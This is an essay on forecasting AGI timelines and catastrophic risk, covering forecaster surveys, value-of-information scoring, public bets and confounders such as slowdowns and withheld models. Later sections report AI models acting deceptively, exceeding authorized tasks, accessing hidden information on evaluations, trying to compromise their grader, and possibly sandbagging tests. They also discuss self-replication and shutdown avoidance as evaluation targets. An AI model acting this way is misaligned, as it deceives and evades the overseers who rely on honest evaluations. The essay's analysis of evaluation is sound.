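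The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read background material, argued online and held moderated video calls in pairs. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and the study's researchers produced about 250 possible cruxes. The study's researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030.

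The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall had little to do with the debate, because three of the six people who lowered their forecasts credited how governments and the public were responding to AI. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

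The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To illustrate its effect, the researchers chose the pair of opponents for whom the crux had its median value and gave them the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk forecast at the time | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
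| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators would find these abilities. They expected the answer to narrow the gap by 5% on average, to about 21.5 points. (They used a logarithmic measure of disagreement. A plain average of the two possible gaps gives 21.7.) The gap will narrow only if evaluators don't find the abilities. If they do, Blake and Yael will be further apart than when they started.

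Other questions did worse, and one of them, whether American growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, had no value for the median member of either group. Participants couldn't even agree on whether much faster growth would be a good or bad sign. If world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of them would expect a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower one and four the same. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would show how powerful AI had become.

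The groups also considered whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median skeptic 20%. Results from 2026 seem to meet this condition, so both forecasts were probably too low. But the skeptics' median risk forecast was 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it didn't, so the result may do little to bring the groups together.

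Each group's most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. For the skeptics, those people were other superforecasters, and for the concerned group, they were five named alignment researchers. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it would make no difference if those researchers changed their minds. So a change in expert opinion in 2029 might persuade only the people who already trusted those experts.

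The 5% figure probably understates how much evidence from 2029 and 2030 could narrow disagreements about AGI dates. It concerns a catastrophe that might come as late as 2100, and events before 2030 can provide only limited evidence about that. A skeptic who gives the catastrophe a 0.1% chance also can't expect to move much, because expecting more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% would be inconsistent with the current estimate. But someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance could revise that estimate substantially in either direction.

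Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. But they differed over when AI would go on to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the skeptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

Scientists who work with their opponents report mixed results too. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of answers were that beliefs had changed and 24% were that they had not. The other 41% were that it was complicated, often because both theories had become more precise without either side winning.

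### The value of a question

The institute ranked its questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast. Let U be the event the forecaster ultimately cares about and C the indicator. The measure can be written as:

value of information = P(C) × D[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U if not C), P(U)]

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

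D is zero if the new forecast q equals the old forecast p, and it grows as q moves away from p. Dividing the total by the value of learning U itself gives a percentage of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives an indicator a 35% chance of occurring, and would move her forecast to 28% if it occurred and 15.7% if it didn't. That indicator scores about 2% of the maximum.

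For a forecaster at 50%, a question that scores 5% is as informative as a test that moves them to either 63% or 37%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. The earlier example of a 2030 without AGI used an invented test for long, loosely defined projects with a ratio of four, which would score about 28%. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's single best question, the median score was 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the skeptics. The invented test was therefore much stronger than the best question most of these forecasters could find, although they were looking for evidence about a harder question.

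In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews could produce better questions. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would significantly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Participants could make one event depend on another, forming a branching tree. The researchers wrote 75 questions from these interviews, and eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would change their forecasts.

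Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The scores were still low. The best question for 2030, about AI systems freezing people's assets or restricting their movement on a large scale, scored 3.6%, and one about revenue from deep learning scored 1.7%. The ranking is tentative because it relies on quick guesses by only eight forecasters about a remote event, but it suggests that a question's popularity is a poor guide to its usefulness.

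Value of information can make an important indicator look useless if people consider the outcome unlikely. The median skeptic in the earlier study would have raised their risk forecast tenfold if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. A few such indicators are worth tracking as well.

The scores also depend on people correctly predicting their own reactions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. The same check would be valuable for AGI forecasts, because people who commit in advance to what a result would mean may still reinterpret it when it arrives.

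### METR's pilot survey

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question much closer to AGI timelines. They had eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimate how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When the forecasters assumed that by 2027 AI would outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 2.5.

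METR concluded that seeing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement, but that seems right only if AI succeeds. Suppose both groups gave success a 30% chance. To average 8% across both outcomes, the superforecasters' forecasts would have to fall to about 4% if AI failed, while the experts' would stay near 20%. Failure would then widen the gap to 16 points. Medians don't have to follow this arithmetic exactly, but one result of a test can easily settle a disagreement that the other would deepen.

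Both groups would have learned little from an AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected this by 2027. One participant also doubted that a high score would mean much, since developers would probably train for the test to some extent, even if unintentionally.

The forecasters disagreed even more about what faster progress would do to the world. They considered four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. This gap did not close when they assumed that progress became three or ten times as fast. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would mean that AGI had arrived, but superforecasters were split on that and doubted that AGI would have such effects anyway.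 These numbers are only suggestive, because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

### Two bets on AI progress

A public bet commits both sides to a test and a date before either knows the result. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil said one would, and Kapor said none would. The winner's chosen charity gets the money. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, explains that this was to be the first long-term bet run by the Long Now Foundation.

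In the bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, judges interview the computer and human participants by text and then vote. The rules require at least three trials but leave some matters to a committee's "best judgment", according to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* Traders there gave Kurzweil a 60% chance in July 2025. Later that year, forecasters gave an AI an 85% chance of passing on the Metaculus version of the question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). The Manifold market pays out only if the foundation announces a winner, which may explain part of the difference.

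Kurzweil could lose his bet even if AI is capable enough to pass the test. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that no company will train a model to lie about being human as thoroughly as the test requires. A computer might also give itself away by knowing too much. A pass would be clearer evidence of ability, but it might not change many people's minds. When McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about this bet, it scored only 0.27% as evidence about extinction.

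The other bet has already ended. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu responded to a claim that dangerous AI might be three to seven years away. They bet that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by a fixed date. Barnett later reviewed each milestone.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a set of exam questions | The existing trend already pointed above 90% within a few years |
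| One model trained with over 10³⁰ operations, or on $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would easily reach this |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest coding problems in APPS | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than people had said |
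| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably at human speed | Probably still right to doubt this one |
| Tesla cars that make less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | 100,000 miles is not very far |

One person accepted the bet for the start of 2026, with $500 on each side. Another accepted a version for 2030 in which Barnett and Besiroglu risked $500 to win $1,500. At those odds they needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, and Barnett said he expected to lose. Critics pointed out that someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance within seven years had no reason to take the other side, so the bet didn't test the claim it was meant to answer.

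Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both more than two years before the first deadline. After scores on MATH improved sharply in 2022, Barnett looked at the problems himself and concluded mainly that the test "turned out to be surprisingly easy". His median date for AI radically transforming human life did eventually move from about 2070 to 2047, and he considered the mid-2030s most likely. Another user argued that losing should have led him to accept a date between 2025 and 2029. Barnett replied that impressive software could still take a long time to transform the world.

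It is hard to say how much of the 23-year change came from the bet, since Barnett was watching the same new models as everyone else. He has since taken the optimistic side in bets about economic growth. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan expects to lose an earlier AI bet to Barnett but still offers him another on the same theme. Caplan seems to have accepted that AI is more capable than he thought, but not that it will transform the economy.

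### Designing an indicator for both sides

Opposing forecasters need a detailed definition to avoid later disputes. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a $300,000 bet on whether, by the end of 2033, American output per person, adjusted for inflation, will rise within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that it will, against the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. The terms name the official data series, exclude rebounds from recessions and count only humans in the population. Official revisions to the data can't reopen the bet once the parties have settled it.

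A precise definition doesn't guarantee a useful test. At odds of four to one, the bet shows only that one side puts the chance above about 20% and the other puts it below. Growth of 15% would persuade nearly everyone that something extraordinary had happened, but its absence by 2033 could mean either that AGI hadn't arrived or that businesses had been slow to adopt it.

In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes another attempt, by the writer Freddie deBoer, who offered to bet Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that the economy would remain basically normal through February 2029. DeBoer chose economic statistics because people can keep changing what they mean by AGI. He wins only if all 17 of his conditions hold. One is that no occupational category loses half its jobs, which Manifold traders gave a 71% chance. If one did, deBoer would lose the bet, even though AI could cause that while remaining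 far from AGI.

A test loses its value once both sides expect AI to pass it. RE-Bench had reached that point by 2025, and Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones were close to it when the pair chose them. A test for 2030 needs to be hard enough that skeptics still expect AI to fail.

The test should also be hard to train for. Developers can raise a model's score on a fixed set of problems without making it much better at other work. They can also leave a model unable to pass the Turing test because no company wants to sell a model that passes as human. Both results depend partly on what companies choose to train. Secret tasks taken from ordinary work reduce this problem, because companies already want their models to do such work well and can't train them on the exact tasks.

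The six-month trial in which AI and new employees do the same unfamiliar job comes closest to meeting these requirements. AI passes if it matches the median employee by the end of 2030. Suppose Ana and Ben, who still put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60% and 20%, agree that AI has an 85% chance of passing if AGI is coming by then and a 10% chance if it isn't. Ana then gives AI a 55% chance of passing, and Ben gives it 25%. A pass would raise their AGI forecasts to 93% and 68%, while a failure would lower them to 20% and 4%. Either result would narrow the 40-point gap between them, to 25 points after a pass or 16 after a failure.

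This works because they expect different results but agree about what each result would mean. They would have to write down the 85% and the 10% before the trial began. Otherwise Ben could dismiss a pass because the job had been too easy, and Ana could dismiss a failure because the employer had given the AI too little help.

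## What could make the evidence from 2029–2030 hard to read?

Much of the evidence from the end of the decade could be hard to read because slow progress looks much the same whether AGI is hard to build, people chose to slow it down, or a war or financial crisis got in the way. For example, even if Ana and Ben agreed in advance on what the six-month trial would mean, they could still argue about a failure if AI companies had spent 2029 holding back their best models. Ben would say that AGI is far away, and Ana would say that the trial had not been a fair test of AI.

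### How a slowdown changes the inference

Forecasters often deal with this by assuming no slowdown. Todd's scenario weights leave out a major deliberate pause, and Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same update, they urge companies to pause, but a pause would make their forecast impossible to check. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that he would be surprised to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028, but only "if we do nothing to slow down".

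The worked example of a 2030 without AGI shows how much this matters. Suppose a substantial slowdown has a 30% chance in each of Todd's scenarios. It would raise the chance of no AGI by the end of 2030 from 10% to 90% in the fast scenario and from 90% to 100% in the medium one.

| What the forecaster knows, given no AGI by the end of 2030 | Fast | Medium | Long and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was no slowdown | 7% | 44% | 49% |
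| There was a slowdown | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Nobody can tell | 19% | 39% | 42% |

If the forecaster knows about the slowdown, the weights are almost back to their starting values of 40%, 30% and 30%, so the forecaster has learned almost nothing from four years without AGI.

Two equally flat years could also reasonably move a forecaster in opposite directions, depending on what caused the slowdown. The numbers here are invented to show how. Companies are more likely to slow down deliberately when their models alarm them. If the chance of a deliberate slowdown is 45% in the fast scenario and 15% in the other two, seeing one raises the probability of the fast scenario to 64%, well above where it started. Investors are more likely to panic when AI disappoints. If the chance of a financial crisis is 10% in the fast scenario, 20% in the middle one and 40% in the long one, and a crisis affects progress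 equally in all three, seeing one lowers the probability of the fast scenario to 17% and raises that of the long one to 56%.

### Voluntary slowdowns

Calls for a slowdown in AI development became common in 2026. In June, Anthropic proposed a coordinated way to pause that would let companies verify that their rivals had stopped, according to WTOP's *Anthropic urges a way to pause AI development as risks grow* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed about how to pace it. One signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

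Dario Amodei went further on September 12, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He did not ask companies to stop training models. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2029, a two-year delay would push it past the end of 2030.

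These calls have so far shown little sign of slowing the industry as a whole. METR's investigation at Anthropic, which found progress running at about twice its earlier rate, continued for almost seven weeks after Amodei's essay. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, says Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, and describes these commitments as a strong incentive against any pause.

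A joint slowdown also faces legal obstacles. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat one as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. American antitrust officials have said companies can already cooperate on safety without an exemption. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the government's 2014 guidance on sharing cybersecurity information, a possible model, doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development.

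Individual companies have slowed down on their own. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. In September it paused training again after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

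A two-week pause is too short to show up in the data. If the time horizon doubles every four months, losing two weeks of progress makes it about 8% shorter than it would have been, while losing two years makes it 64 times shorter. Real pauses probably delay progress by less than their full length, because researchers can keep working on ideas and smaller experiments while the big runs are on hold.

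To correct for a pause, an analyst needs to know its dates, which training runs it stopped, and what the company did with its chips and staff during it. OpenAI's August announcement provides some useful detail, including an estimate that new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the model activity it covers. But it describes the delay to research only as "great", and an analyst would need a number to adjust a trend for it.

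*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Amodei has also raised the idea of a "speed limit" on AI's self-improvement. Such a limit would interfere with the test for a self-sustaining feedback loop. If companies agreed to improve their models no faster than they did in 2024, staff could report more uplift every year while progress slowed to its 2024 pace. A loop that was fading by itself would produce the same pattern. Looking at what was scarce might be the best way to tell the two apart. Under a speed limit, companies would have promising experiments and enough chips to run them, but would choose not to. If the loop were fading, they would be running every experiment they could and getting less from each.

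### Bans, export rules, crises and war

Legislators have proposed stricter limits. In September, Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reported on a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence in the United States, and a similar British bill from Labour politician Alex Sobel. President Trump opposes slowing down, and told reporters after meeting Xi Jinping that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

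The effects of a law restricting AI may be hard to measure, even though its date is easy to establish. Sobel's bill would ban any system that "could disempower state authorities". Companies facing such a limit would probably stop somewhat below it. If several leveled off at similar scores, the cause would more likely be the law than the limits of the technology. Others might continue in secret, so public data would show a plateau even though progress had continued. Analysts would need inspectors' records of large data centers as well as the text of the law.

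The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which makes it harder to tell whether a Chinese company that falls behind has weaker methods or fewer chips. A record of the compute used for each major Chinese model, including compute rented abroad, would let analysts compare companies that had similar resources. The restrictions probably have little effect on how good the world's best model is, because the leading models are American.

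If a financial crisis slows AI, the order of events is the most useful clue to whether the slowdown is evidence about AI itself. The fall in chip stocks in late 2026, for example, came while demand for chips still exceeded supply. If credit became scarce across the economy in 2029 while AI revenue kept rising, the slowdown would be mostly bad luck. If AI revenue leveled off first and lenders then withdrew, the crisis would be evidence about AI. Monthly revenue, chip rental prices and borrowing costs for companies with no stake in AI would usually show which came first. A crisis could take a while to affect models, because companies with non-cancellable contracts would keep receiving compute as long as they and their suppliers stayed solvent.

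A conflict over Taiwan, if one happened, would leave a gap in the evidence, though nobody would mistake it for a failure of the technology. If deliveries of new chips stopped at the end of 2028, and compute would otherwise have kept tripling every year, developers would have a third of the expected compute after one year and a ninth after two. Analysts could then compare AI's abilities with the compute that developers actually had, using a model such as the one by Whitfill and colleagues. If AI did as well as the model predicted for that amount, the conflict would explain the slowdown. The same correction works for a financial crisis but works badly for a deliberate slowdown, because the chips would still be there and total compute would look normal.

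### Models the public can't see

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do. It had improved in other ways and was less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. A chart of released models has a gap where GPT-6.1 Astra would have been, and an analyst can't tell from that gap whether OpenAI's models had stopped improving. The analyst would need the withheld model's scores and the date its training ended.

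Companies also keep models to themselves for ordinary commercial reasons. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic, for example, depended partly on models the public could not use. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, says companies can use something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public with the same models. Even a released model may therefore achieve more inside the company.

If the best public model is six months behind the best internal one and time horizons double every four months, public data understates the best internal model's time horizon by a factor of 2.8. If the doubling time has fallen to two months, the factor is eight. At the end of 2030, outsiders may therefore see only what AI could do in mid-2030, and the gap in ability will be largest if AI is improving very fast.

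A growing delay distorts the measured rate of progress, though a constant one does not. Suppose the delay grows from three months to nine over two years, perhaps because safety testing takes longer. The public would see 18 months of progress in 24 months, so a doubling time of four months would look like more than five. A forecaster could easily mistake this for the start of the slowdown that Todd predicts.

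Internal and public measures can differ for reasons other than secrecy. Todd could not get a clear explanation for why Anthropic's capabilities index and Epoch AI's diverge. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics affects the top scores more in Epoch AI's. Running both indexes on the same models would settle this.

### What evaluators with access could add

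Outside evaluators can see unreleased models and check a company's account of its own pauses. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026 for a report on catastrophic risk. The risk report covered both the models' capabilities and their behavior. If METR repeated it every year and measured capability the same way each time, forecasters would have much of the evidence they now lack.

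OpenAI's newest agreements are narrower, and none is designed to measure the pace of progress. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the four groups of assessors that OpenAI signed up on November 16. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review alignment tests for six weeks, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

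Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired consider the November terms a retreat from that promise. But one useful term lets Apollo explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, much as METR could at Anthropic.

It is also unclear who will do all this work, or who will pay for it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes a computer scientist, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who thinks evaluators need a viable business model. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

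### Models that recognize tests and companies that shade results

AI models can behave differently when they know they are being evaluated, as The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) notes. A model might score too low because it hides an ability to avoid being restricted, or too high because it cheats. Business Standard reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly accessing hidden information that helped it with hard evaluations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

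Evaluators can compare a model's test results with its performance on ordinary work not presented as a test. If it does noticeably better on the work, it may be holding back on tests. Worse performance on the work might mean that it is cheating on tests, or only that the tests are tidier than real jobs. Reading the records of what the model did would help, unless models learn to hide such behavior from the records too.

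Companies also have mixed motives. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors think its technology is improving quickly, but a company whose safety policy limits acceleration has a reason to report a figure just below the limit. According to Brinsa, METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August would have been more informative if it had put the speedup at roughly two instead of below two, the threshold in the company's policy. A company could also cite safety as the reason for delaying a model that was in fact disappointing, so outsiders should want to see a withheld model's scores as well as its faults.

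### Records to start now

Most of these problems would be manageable with the right records, but nobody can go back in 2030 and collect them.

| Record | What it would help to tell apart | Who has proposed or begun it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the same secret tasks for every leading model, dated by the end of training | Stalled progress and delayed releases | METR has tested internal models at four companies, and Anthropic scores its own |
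| The same questions about uplift every year | Real gains and changing enthusiasm | METR has surveyed technical workers |
| The size and purpose of large training runs | Scarce chips and unused ones | METR suggested in 2025 that the US government prepare to require reports, and Kokotajlo wants a public database updated in real time |
| The dates and effects of pauses | Choice and failure | OpenAI has announced its own |
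| Forecasts with stated assumptions about slowdowns | Bad forecasts and changed circumstances | The AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts |

Repeating METR's survey would help show how reliable its answers are. In spring 2026, METR used the same wording to ask about each year, and respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate these gains. If METR repeats the survey in March 2027, it can check the prediction and ask the same people about March 2026 again. If they then say 1.5 instead of 2, their memories are unreliable, and so is the reported growth in these gains.

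Disclosure of training runs will meet more resistance, because companies fear showing competitors how to go faster. METR has suggested levels of disclosure, in which some information goes only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. Companies could, for example, deposit sealed records with an intermediary every quarter, to be opened in 2031. Few technical secrets from 2027 would still be worth much by then, but the compute figures would be just as useful to forecasters.

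Registering forecasts takes little effort. Each forecaster should give one probability of AGI with a slowdown and one without, and define a slowdown in advance, for example as at least two leading companies stopping their largest training runs for six months or more. If a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 70% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, their overall probability should be 55% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20%). If a slowdown happens and AGI does not arrive by 2030, this tests only the 20% forecast, and the 70% forecast could still have been right.
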